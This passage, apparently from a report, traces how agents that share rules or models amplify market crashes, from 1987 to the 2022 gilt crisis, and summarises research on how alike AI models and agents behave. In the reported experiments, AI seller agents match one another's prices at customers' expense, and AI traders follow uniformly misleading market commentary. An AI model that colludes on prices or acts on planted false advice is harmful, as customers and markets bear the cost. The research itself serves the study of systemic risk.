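In *Market opacity and fragility*, Cespa and Vives (2026) criticise the models of Gennotte and Leland and of Jacklin and colleagues for a different reason. Both models rely on some traders acting without a clear reason, or on rational traders being unaware of part of the demand. Cespa and Vives show that liquidity can collapse even if every trader is rational and nobody has better information about what the shares are worth. The outcome depends on whether traders can see one another's orders.

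The model has two rounds of trading. In the first, a group of investors learns that it will receive a risky asset whose value moves with the share price, so it sells shares to reduce the risk, or buys them if its exposure is the opposite. In the second, the group trades again alongside a new group that has a risk of its own. Professional dealers take the other side of these trades, but they also dislike risk.

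If the market is transparent, the new investors can see what the first group needs. When the first group is selling, the new investors can place buy orders to profit from the low price, and these orders support the price. Investors also trade less when trading is expensive, so the market tends to stabilize.

In an opaque market, the new investors don't know whether the first group is buying or selling, so they can't predict the price their own orders will get. If the first group's trades start to affect the price more, this uncertainty grows and the new investors trade less. That makes the price more predictable for the first group, which then trades more and affects the price even more. As a result, the people who face the highest trading costs may also trade the most.

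The market may have more than one possible outcome if opacity is high enough, dealers can bear little risk, and the share's value and the investors' needs are very uncertain. A small shock can then push it from high liquidity to low, as can losing a few of the dealers who are always present, for example in a cyberattack. Even with only one possible outcome, a small change can sharply reduce liquidity.

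Cespa and Vives find that greater transparency increases total welfare in the market when there is only one possible outcome, although dealers may lose. As transparency rises from a low level, their measure of total trading costs in the second round first falls and then rises.

The investors in this model do not use portfolio insurance, and the two groups' needs are unrelated. Cespa and Vives note that some of their results would be weaker if those needs were correlated. In October 1987 the insurers all responded to the same fall in prices, so the model is better at explaining why buyers disappeared than why so many investors needed to sell at once.

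## Later market failures and the first system-wide stress tests

Since 1987, selling has set off more selling several times in markets where few traders followed the portfolio insurance rule. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) explain how this can happen under many different rules.

### Endogenous risk

Danielsson and Shin define endogenous risk as risk from shocks that a system itself generates and amplifies, as opposed to exogenous risk, which comes from outside, like a storm. Endogenous risk appears whenever people react to their environment and their reactions change it.

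Their main illustration is the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames. It opened on 10 June 2000, swayed so violently that some people clung to the rails, and then stayed closed for over 18 months. The bridge could easily carry the crowd's weight, but a person walking also pushes slightly sideways, left then right. If a thousand people walk at random, these pushes should almost cancel, and the chance that everyone falls into step by luck is close to zero. But when the bridge moves, they all adjust their balance at the same moment, which makes it move more. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly as the crowd increased to 156 people but sharply with ten more, so a test with a hundred people would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

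Danielsson and Shin argue that banks treated markets like roulette, where nobody's bet affects the wheel, although markets in a crisis are more like poker. The roulette view works well enough when traders hold different positions and follow different strategies, but it fails when many hold the same positions and have to react in the same way.

A risk limit can force them to do that. Many banks limit their value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on one bad day. Suppose a bank with a £25 million limit holds £1 billion of bonds with a daily volatility of 1 percent. If returns follow a normal distribution, the bank will lose more than about £23 million on only one day in a hundred. If volatility then rises to 1.5 percent, the estimate rises to about £35 million, and the bank has to sell about £285 million of bonds to get back under its limit.

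That is prudent for one bank. But if 20 banks hold the same bonds and use the same kind of model, they all have to sell, for a total of £5.7 billion. Their sales move prices and raise volatility again. If volatility reaches 2 percent, each bank has to sell another £179 million. Other banks might normally buy, but they have reached their limits too.

In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (2010), Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand describe the result as a fixed point. Traders act on the risk they perceive, their actions determine the actual risk, and the market settles where perceived and actual risk match. In the earlier example, portfolio insurers reach a fixed point by raising their volatility estimate until it settles at about 24 percent.

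Supervisors sometimes recognised the problem and relaxed a rule. For several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, British authorities suspended a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25 percent fall in the market. Enforcing it could have made them all sell shares. But suspending a safety rule during a crisis leaves each insurer with less protection if prices keep falling. Danielsson and Shin thought supervisors still generally assessed each institution on its own.

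### The quantitative funds, August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered unprecedented losses. These funds bought shares that their models rated highly and sold short those rated poorly, borrowing them and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Such a fund makes money if the shares it buys do better than the shares it sells short, whether the whole market rises or falls.

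Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that at least one large portfolio of this type was closed very quickly. From the speed and the effect on prices, they infer that its owner was probably forced to close it, perhaps by a margin call. Selling the portfolio's shares lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and buying back its short positions raised the prices of shares those funds had sold short, so they lost money on both. For example, a fund with $100 million of capital might own $400 million of shares and be short another $400 million. If the shares it owns fall 3 percent and the shares it has sold short rise 3 percent, the fund loses $24 million, almost a quarter of its capital, and may have to close positions as well.

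In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) traced the selling to two bursts, one lasting 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and the other running from the open until 1:00 p.m. on 6 August. They also simulated a market maker who trades very frequently, and found that it lost money in the week of 6 August but made money before and after. They inferred from this that real market makers had suddenly withdrawn their capital, starting on 8 August. Arbitrageurs had withdrawn in a similar way on the afternoon of the 1987 crash.

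The funds' policies were probably similar but not identical. Each fund had its own model, but many models used the same kinds of information, such as a company's accounting value relative to its share price. Such a strategy could look sound in a test on past prices, because the test would not include a rival's sudden need to sell the same shares. Shared holdings and borrowing linked the funds, and the borrowing turned modest price moves into large losses.

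Unlike portfolio insurance, these strategies did not require a fund to sell when the market fell. The pressure came instead from lenders and risk limits. The funds were buying some shares while selling others, so their trades partly cancelled out in the index, and anyone watching only the index could have missed the damage.

Khandani and Lo inferred this explanation from hedge-fund data and simulated portfolios rather than the funds' own trading records, and they call it a hypothesis.

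### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points, quickly recovered most of the loss and closed down 348 (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010). The staffs of the two American market regulators published their joint findings on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010).

*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, summarises the findings. Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. Then one institution used a program to sell 75,000 index futures contracts, worth over $4 billion. Within minutes, arbitrageurs spread the fall to other markets.

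The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. That would have been a reasonable way to limit price impact if high volume meant that many investors wanted to buy. But much of the volume that afternoon came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth. As they traded more, the program sold faster. Other participants withdrew, and some securities traded at prices that Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* calls "absurd". Futures began to recover after an automatic five-second trading halt.

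The large seller, the fast traders and the arbitrageurs followed different rules, and trading under each rule triggered trading under the next. Only the withdrawal resembled the 1987 pattern, because many firms reacted to the same disorder by leaving the market. A test that ran many copies of the seller's program together would therefore have missed most of what happened. It is doubtful that the program was sound even by itself, since it had no limit on the price it would accept.

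People still disagree about how much of the fall the one seller caused. The exchange that ran the futures market objected that the seller's contracts were only a small part of the day's volume. The seller's orders also account for only a small part of the fall under Kyle and Obizhaeva's formulas, described earlier. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with misleading other traders by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. His guilty plea the next year did not settle how much of the fall he had caused.

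### British pension funds, autumn 2022

The closest of these cases to 1987 began with a different kind of insurance, which British pension schemes used to protect themselves against falling interest rates. A scheme must pay pensions for decades, and when rates fall, it needs more money today to cover them. Many schemes therefore used liability-driven investment (LDI), which holds assets that gain value as the cost of the pensions rises. These were mainly gilts, or British government bonds. LDI funds often bought them with borrowed money so that the schemes could keep some of their own money in shares and other investments.

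They borrowed partly through repo, in which a fund sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. This works like a loan secured on the bond. If the bond loses value, the lender asks for more security, called collateral.

Suppose an LDI fund has £100 million of capital and borrows £200 million to hold £300 million of long-dated gilts. Gilt yields then rise by one percentage point, and the gilts lose about 20 percent, or £60 million. The fund now has £240 million of gilts and £40 million of capital, so its gilts are worth six times its capital instead of three. To get back to three times, it must either raise £40 million from the pension scheme or sell £120 million of gilts.

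This is the same arithmetic as constant-proportion portfolio insurance, with a multiplier of 3 and the debt in place of the floor. If the fund has to restore its old ratio, it sells as prices fall.

Gilt yields jumped in September 2022 after the British government announced large tax cuts. LDI and pension funds sold about £38 billion of gilts in the first three weeks, according to the final report on the Bank of England's first system-wide exercise (Bank of England, 2024). Falling prices increased the funds' need for cash, so they sold more gilts and prices fell further. The Bank began buying gilts temporarily on 28 September.

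The Bank describes the £38 billion of sales as far more than average daily trading in long-term gilts, which was £12 billion, but the sales took place over three weeks. Spread evenly, they come to about £2.5 billion a day, or roughly a fifth of normal volume. The real sales were probably less even, and they mattered because few investors were ready to buy.

The policies were very similar, since the funds held the same kind of bond for the same reason. For each scheme, the hedge did much of what it was meant to do. The gilts lost value, but so did the present value of the pensions the scheme owed. A scheme could therefore run out of collateral while being no worse off on paper, and it would have passed a test that compared only its assets and liabilities.

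The portfolio insurance of 1987 was itself a rule for selling as prices fell, whereas LDI funds sold because they had borrowed. They could have avoided many of the sales if they had held more cash or if the pension schemes had sent help faster. Operational problems were an important part of the crisis. Regulators later told LDI funds to hold enough collateral to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points, and expected pension schemes to be able to send more collateral within five days. LDI funds now borrow much less.

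### From testing firms to testing the system

In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor gives a bank or insurer a bad scenario, such as a deep recession, and the firm works out how much it would lose. This is a single-agent evaluation in this report's sense. Danielsson and Shin warned in 2002 that such a test should not assume that other market conditions stay the same, because the shock may change what everyone else does. They suggested using economic models to calculate those reactions.

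Central banks built models of whole financial systems, but according to the Bank of England, the models did not capture well how firms behave under stress. In June 2023 the Bank launched the system-wide exploratory scenario, which it calls the first exercise of its kind in the world. The Bank asked the firms themselves what they would do in the scenario and combined their answers.

About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearinghouses. Their answers covered businesses responsible for over 60 percent of gilt trading and more than 90 percent of LDI that used borrowing. The Bank also spoke to about 20 other firms.

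The scenario lasted ten business days. A geopolitical crisis pushed gilt yields up by 1.15 percentage points, a little less than in the 2022 crisis, and a medium-sized hedge fund failed. The Bank gave participants a day-by-day story and the paths of about 40 market prices and indicators.

In the first round, each fund, insurer and pension scheme calculated its losses and the cash it would need, and explained what it would buy, sell or borrow and why. Banks reported how much they would lend to these clients and how many bonds they would buy. The Bank of England checked the answers, scaled them up to represent the whole market, and compared what the banks and their clients expected of each other.

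It then met the participants and told them where their plans conflicted. For the second round, it made the scenario worse to reflect their first answers, with corporate bond prices falling further and repo becoming harder to get. Participants again reported what they would do.

### Loans that the banks did not plan to make

The clearest conflict was over repo. More than half of the participating fund managers counted on extra repo to meet at least some urgent needs for cash. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. Banks were willing to renew almost all existing loans but would increase them for fewer than a fifth of the client entities.

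The banks had enough money to lend but held back, mainly because they worried that borrowers might fail, which was prudent for each bank. A fund that tested itself could assume that a loan would be available, and a bank that tested itself had no reason to add up every fund's backup plan. The conflict appeared only when someone compared the funds' answers with the banks' answers.

In this scenario it did little harm, because the funds needed little extra repo and most had cash they could use. With less cash, they might have had to sell bonds, and investors who needed to borrow to buy those bonds could have been refused loans too.

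The exercise also found a shortage of buyers for corporate bonds issued in pounds. Banks were willing to take on about £4 billion of them, and five banks accounted for 85 percent of that. Investors wanted to sell about £3 billion more than anyone would buy. Even after the Bank lowered prices in the second round, about £2 billion of sell orders had no buyer.

Many pension schemes had agreed in advance which assets they would sell if their LDI funds needed money, and they expected to sell at almost any price. Some possible buyers needed weeks or months to enter the market. Keeping cash ready for a crisis lowers returns in normal times, so few buyers did it. This resembles the shortage of ready buyers in Grossman's model.

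The danger in the corporate bond market was a steep fall in prices caused by too few buyers. The Bank did not find that lower prices would set off many further sales.

The gilt market coped better. Investors sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, and banks and hedge funds bought them, but the sales used up 70 percent of what banks were willing to hold without charging more for the risk. An extra £0.5 billion of the longest-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

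The Bank also noticed that many firms measured risk in similar ways, often from recent market data. Their limits may loosen together after a quiet period and tighten together in a crisis, as in the value-at-risk example.

### What the exercise could not capture

Participants reported what they intended to do, but they may act differently in a crisis, as many insured pension funds did in October 1987. The Bank of England expects that banks might be more cautious in a real crisis than they said they would be.

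The Bank supplied the prices and revised them once, so the firms' trades did not set them either. The earlier formula for the feedback gain gives a rough idea of how much this could miss. If each fall causes another half as large, the total is twice the first fall, and two rounds of answers would show 1.75 times the first. If each fall causes another nine-tenths as large, the total is ten times the first, but two rounds would show only about 2.7 times. The method therefore works worst when a market is close to collapse. A simulation in which agents trade with one another can run for many more rounds, though its agents may be less realistic than actual firms.

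The sample consisted mostly of large firms, so the Bank had to estimate how smaller pension schemes would react. The Bank also simplified many details of trading, and two weeks was too short to show how a long recession would weaken the banks.

The results also depended heavily on the date, because firms' positions could change and make the outcome much worse even if their rules stayed the same. The Bank used positions from 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. A year later they were borrowing about £50 billion more than they lent. The Bank estimated that if banks then cut repo lending to them by 10 percent in a similar crisis, hedge funds might sell up to £5 billion of gilts, which would more than double the sales in the exercise.

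### Later exercises

In December 2025 the Bank of England launched a second exercise, on private markets, where funds buy companies or lend to them without using public exchanges. The Bank lists over 40 participating firms and again plans two rounds, with a final report in early 2027. *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (Bank of England, 2026) describes a global recession that lasts five years. This longer scenario should show some of the slow damage that a two-week test leaves out.

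Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that AI is one option under discussion for the next exercise, though the Bank of England has made no decision. Officials worry that AI agents used for trading could respond to a crisis in similar ways and make it worse. In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard it can be to control single agents and groups of them.

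## How alike AI agents act when they share a model

In 1987, funds using the same portfolio insurance program sold at the same time because they put the same market level into the same formula. Copies of one AI model have a similar reason to act alike. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and on its context, which is the instructions, documents and earlier messages it is given. All copies have the same weights, so if a thousand of them also get the same instructions and news, they are in much the same position as a thousand funds using one program.

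The hedging formula gives one answer for each price, while a language model usually generates its words partly at random, so two copies with the same context can act differently. Copies that work for different people also receive different instructions and documents. But the insured funds also had different floors and end dates, which changed the size of their orders but not the direction.

Copies of a model can also reason about one another. The insurance formula had no term for other funds' sales, but an AI agent with a reason to sell can consider that thousands of other agents probably have the same reason. It might then wait, sell less, or try to sell first. This helps only if the copies reach different conclusions.

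### Anthropic's conformity experiments

Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a browser-based fantasy game, and gave them a shared forum and store of code. An agent starting new work on shared code opens a "branch", which it can name almost anything. In an early version of the experiment, agents running on the same model all started at once, and 18 out of 30 chose the name "mvp-game-loop". Any two of them picked at random had at least a 35 percent chance of sharing a name.

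In a writers' workshop where agents were given no guidance on what to write about, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic told another group to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which computes how light falls on a scene, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Agents could also communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

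The job queue described earlier is the closest of these cases to 1987. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Sending requests often is a reasonable policy for an agent whose rivals send them rarely, and a test with one agent might well have shown that it worked.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and contexts and won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents facing the same situation to act much more alike than people would. The experiments alone can't establish that, because they are striking examples with no human comparison group, and Anthropic does not report how often such conformity occurred across all its runs.

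### Whether copies can avoid one another

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models with people by putting twelve open-ended questions, such as "name a city" or "name a colour", to 301 people and 16 language models. They asked each model every question 50 times under each of three conditions. In the first, any valid answer would do. In the second, the player won only by matching another player's answer, and in the third only by giving a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

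| Condition | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The last row is the relevant one for a fund that needs to sell when others are not selling. The incentive cut agreement between copies from 58 to 27 percent, but they still gave the same answer about seven times as often as people did. The models' written reasoning usually interpreted the task correctly and searched for an obscure answer, but copies that search for an obscure city in the same way can easily find the same one.

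Telling a model that the other player was an exact copy made little difference on average, although it helped models that do not reason step by step before answering. Giving the copies personas based on the human participants brought their behaviour closer to that of people, but they were still worse at giving different answers. Having a model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random worked better, cutting agreement between copies to 12 percent. So the models could vary their answers fairly well when explicitly told to randomise, but mostly did not do so unprompted. Agreement ranged across models from 11 percent, in the last condition, to 93 percent. Models that reason step by step did better, so models newer than those tested in November 2025 may too.

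An investor in a falling market has far fewer options than someone naming a city. If the only choices are to sell now or wait, two agents that each toss a coin still match half the time. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a choice of this kind. In each round, three or four language-model agents decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. They could not communicate, but they saw how many agents had requested a unit in recent rounds. An agent won a point if it made a request when there was room or stayed out when there was an overload, and otherwise lost a point.

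If three agents share one unit and each requests it with a probability of one third, they overload the system in 25.9 percent of rounds. With four agents, two units and a probability of one half, they overload it in 31.25 percent of rounds. Groups of smaller language models overloaded the system 53.8 percent of the time and groups of larger ones 72.5 percent, though Mori and Johnson note that other conditions also differed between those runs.

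The comparison sets a demanding standard for the models, because the prompt told each agent to maximise its own points. In the game with three agents and one unit, purely selfish players who chose independently would each request half the time and overload the system in half the rounds. The smaller models' result was close to that. The larger models did clearly worse, which fits Mori and Johnson's explanation that the agents drew similar conclusions from the same history. If recent rounds were quiet, all the agents could expect capacity to be available and make a request.

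The analogy with 1987 needs correcting, because agents that share a policy need not move together if the policy makes each of them randomise independently. The portfolio insurers' formula had no random element, and their only common input was the price they were all pushing down.

### Why adding agents may not cancel their errors

People often expect the mistakes of many agents to average out. Ross and colleagues worked out how far this fails when the agents are alike. They split each trader's action into two parts:

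action = λ × (true value − price) + residual

The first part is corrective, because it pushes the price towards the true value. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, the trader buys in proportion to the $20 gap, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly the trader responds. The residual is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion, and isn't necessarily a mistake.

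Suppose there are N agents, the residual of each has variance v, and the residuals of any two have correlation r. The variance of the sum then contains v once for each agent and r × v once for each ordered pair of agents, of which there are N × (N − 1). Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

variance of average residual = [N × v + N × (N − 1) × r × v] ÷ N²

= (1 − r) × v ÷ N + r × v

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second does not depend on N. Ross and colleagues call the second term a floor, meaning a lower limit on variance rather than an insured portfolio's minimum value.

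To measure r, they gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They ran each scenario five times per model, averaged the actions, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021, and the floor was 0.010. This implies an r of about 0.48, which gives the following variances:

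| Number of agents | If residuals were independent | With r at 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0100 |

Going from one agent to eight removes almost half of the variance, and going from eight to a thousand removes very little more.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, whether capability was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by ratings based on people's votes between models' answers. Whether two models came from the same company did not predict their correlation, and Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers would not address the main cause of the correlation.

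That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The paper lists eight models for these experiments, two from each of four companies, so a panel of seven has only three pairs that share a company. A comparison based on three pairs could easily miss a real effect. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations, and the regression may overstate how certain the link with capability is. Many of the models are small, cheap versions, so the trend may not continue among the strongest models.

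The residual also includes sensible responses to the trend and the analysts' views, which all the models received. Some of the correlation may therefore arise only because capable models processed the same information competently. Such correlation can still matter in a shared market, because orders placed for good reasons move the price as much as any others.

### Good and bad information in a simulated market

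Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a market with one stock. The stock's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and dropped to 90 after two thirds. The other traders bought and sold at random. All the AI traders in a run used the same model. Ross and colleagues varied the proportion of AI traders in the market and measured the tracking error, which is the average distance between the price and the true value.

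When the AI traders had an accurate but noisy estimate of the value, a larger share of them always reduced the tracking error. In markets with no random traders, the error was about 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, about 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the more capable the model, the larger the error. The errors differed because Gemini placed the largest orders for a given gap and Sonnet the smallest.

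The agreement helped because these traders bought when the price was below the value and sold when it was above, whereas portfolio insurers sold because the price had fallen. The earlier feedback gain, h, was positive for the insurers and is negative for traders like these, so a fall stops sooner when more such traders act together.

In a second experiment, every trader also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was mixed and general, the AI traders still did better than random ones. In the other version, all eight pieces said the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and advised using a lower figure. A trader that followed this advice would value a $120 share at less than $100, so it would sell at $100 when it should have bought. With only AI traders in the market, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as with only random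 traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time.

This result shows that when AI traders share a false belief, their agreement can do harm instead of good, and that adding more of them then makes the harm worse. It is weaker evidence about the effect of sharing a model, because any group of traders following the same bad instructions would have moved together, and there was no comparison group of people or of mixed models. The danger also differs from that of 1987, when the portfolio insurers read the market level correctly but their response to it caused the trouble.

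Ross and colleagues analyse mixed populations mathematically by dividing the residual into three parts: one shared by models of the same family, one shared by all agents because of their surroundings, and one unique to each agent. If these make up 30, 20 and 50 percent of the variance, two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.2. In a very large population, splitting the agents equally among four families lowers the floor from 50 percent of a single agent's variance to 27.5 percent. Adding more families could lower it further, but not below 20 percent.

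In their market, the agents' shared surroundings were mainly identical starting portfolios, which made them run out of cash or shares at similar times. Switching to a different model would not change an agent's portfolio. British pension funds had a similar problem in 2022 because they held the same kind of bond and needed cash at the same time.

Ross and colleagues ran each condition only five times in the first experiment and three times in the second, and they did not vary the number of agents to see whether the floor appears in the market itself. The simulated market had one asset and a fixed rule for setting its price, and nobody could change strategy in response to the AI traders, as real competitors would.

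### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers knew before these experiments that a shared algorithm can be better for each user and worse for all of them together. They call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published the best-known model in 2021. In it, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and each can rank candidates with its own method or with a more accurate one available to both. Each firm does better with the shared method whatever the other does, but if both use it, the two people they hire can be worse on average, because two independent judgments contain more information than one.

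Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that a shared ranking does not reduce the number of jobs, so it need not leave more people unemployed. They add that firms have a reason to look for information their rivals lack, because they can profit from it. A single algorithm could also combine many sources. In their hiring simulations, a combined algorithm did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They are more worried that a shared algorithm will keep choosing familiar options and fail to discover better ones.

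The defence works better for hiring than for a falling market. When one firm hires the top candidate, the next firm hires the second-best, and the candidates' abilities do not change. In October 1987, however, each sale lowered the price for the next seller. A more accurate hedging formula would not have prevented this, because the insurers would still have had a huge amount to sell.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) makes a related criticism of monoculture research, which mostly assumes that the environment stays the same while algorithms make decisions. It simulates a freight market where prices, capacities and ratings respond to the choices of language-model agents. On the first day, the agents agreed as strongly as the older theory predicts, but whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, not on which models they used.

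### How alike different models are

Researchers who directly measure how alike models are have mostly compared their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

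Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adjusted for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and still found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, as Kim and colleagues did.

Such correlations are easier to interpret as a number of independent agents:

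independent equivalent = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

This is the earlier variance formula in another form, since the variance of the average equals v divided by this number. When r is 0.48, as in the trading scenarios, a group of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.1 independent agents.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to language models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten judges built from five small models were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three much more accurate models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were worth only 1.4. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. *Shared Item-Level Error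 Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 rough numerical estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

| Source | Task | Average correlation | Independent equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | Judging answers | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | Judging answers | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
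| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Estimating numbers | 0.59 | 1.65 of 30 |

A majority vote among models that tend to fail on the same questions can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5 percent of the questions correctly. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

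Evidence is mixed on whether models from different companies behave less alike than models from the same company. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models were about as correlated across companies as within them, which supports Ross and colleagues. Kim and colleagues tested far more models and found that sharing a company increased agreement on wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points in their larger set and 2 in the smaller. Mixing models helped much more with choices than with mistakes. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs trying to choose differently made the same choice 27 percent of the time if they were copies of one model and 9 percent if they were different models. Mixing models therefore seems worthwhile, but it doesn't make agents independent.

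Researchers also disagree about how alike models' answers to open-ended questions are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 models often give very similar responses even when a question has countless good ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier paper compares these responses with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to look different, and that it has no human baseline. They also show that changing the prompt makes the answers more varied. Yet when they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the responses compared time to a river.

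Measures of shared error can miss the kind of agreement that caused the damage in 1987. Kim and colleagues exclude questions that both models answer correctly from their main measure, because two accurate models would agree on many of those even if they were independent. In a shared market, however, agreement on correct answers also matters. If two funds each correctly calculate that they must sell 2.5 percent of their insured value, neither has made an error, but the market still has to absorb both sales.

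## What testing one agent can and cannot show

Suppose two funds each test a selling rule on twenty years of recorded prices. One rule is to sell a little whenever the share index falls by 1 percent. The other is to sell the same amount whenever news arrives that should lower the index by 1 percent. Over those twenty years, the index fell only when such news arrived, so both rules would have produced the same trades and returns, and no test on that record can distinguish them.

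The difference appears when many funds use these rules. Sales under the first rule lower the price, which triggers more sales. Sales under the second rule also lower the price, but they create no news, so each fund sells once and stops. The table shows the total fall in the index after news that would lower it by 1 percent on its own. It uses the earlier example, in which 600 clients, each with $100 million, together produce a feedback gain of 0.5.

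| Clients using the rule | Feedback gain | Fall if they react to prices | Fall if they react to news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 1.0008% | 1.0008% |
| 600 | 0.5 | 2% | 1.5% |
| 1,080 | 0.9 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 1,200 | 1 | no limit in this formula | 2% |

With one client, the two falls differ by less than a millionth of a percentage point.

### The argument in general form

Let π stand for a policy and J for the score an agent gets by following it:

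score in the test = J(π, E₀)

score in use = J(π, E(π, n))

A single-agent evaluation measures the score of a policy π in E₀, the environment the tester built. E(π, n) is the environment as it behaves when n agents run π. E₀ does not depend on n, so the tester learns nothing about the policy's score in E(π, n) by repeating the test or using a longer price record. Two policies can have equal scores in E₀ and very different scores when 1,200 agents run each one.

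Both scores also cover only one agent's results and leave out any harm to others. The sellers who matched one another's prices in Anthropic's experiment would each have scored well on profit, while their customers paid more.

AI researchers have made the point less formally for years, often by saying that safety does not compose. Magistrali and Shani credit it to a 2020 research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger and to the report by Hammond and colleagues. Both warned that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system.

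### Models that change what they predict

A closely related problem in machine learning is performative prediction, a term that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. A prediction is performative if using it changes what it predicts. If a navigation app forecasts an empty road and sends all its users there, the road fills up.

An ordinary test measures a model's average error on data collected before anyone used the model. In performative prediction, the relevant measure is the model's average error on D(θ), the data the world produces while people use the model θ. The developer can retrain on the new data, but using the retrained model changes the data again.

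Retraining may eventually reach a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does so if the error function is well behaved and

ε × β ÷ γ < 1

Here ε is how far the data move when the model changes, β is how strongly a change in the data alters the training signal, and γ is how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by εβ/γ or less, so the model converges if εβ/γ is below 1, much as a feedback loop settles when its gain is below 1.

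The earlier example, in which insured funds' trading raises volatility from 16 to 32 percent, fits this description. If the funds all put 32 into their formula, volatility drops to about 21 percent. Further updates give about 26 and then 23, and the values converge on 24 percent.

At 24 percent volatility, every fund's estimate is right, and a test on current data would find no error. But the market is still one and a half times as volatile as it was without the funds. A model can therefore be accurate about a market that its own use has made worse. Running the same updates with a single $100 million fund would not show this, because its trades would raise volatility only from 16 to about 16.01 percent.

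### When one agent is enough

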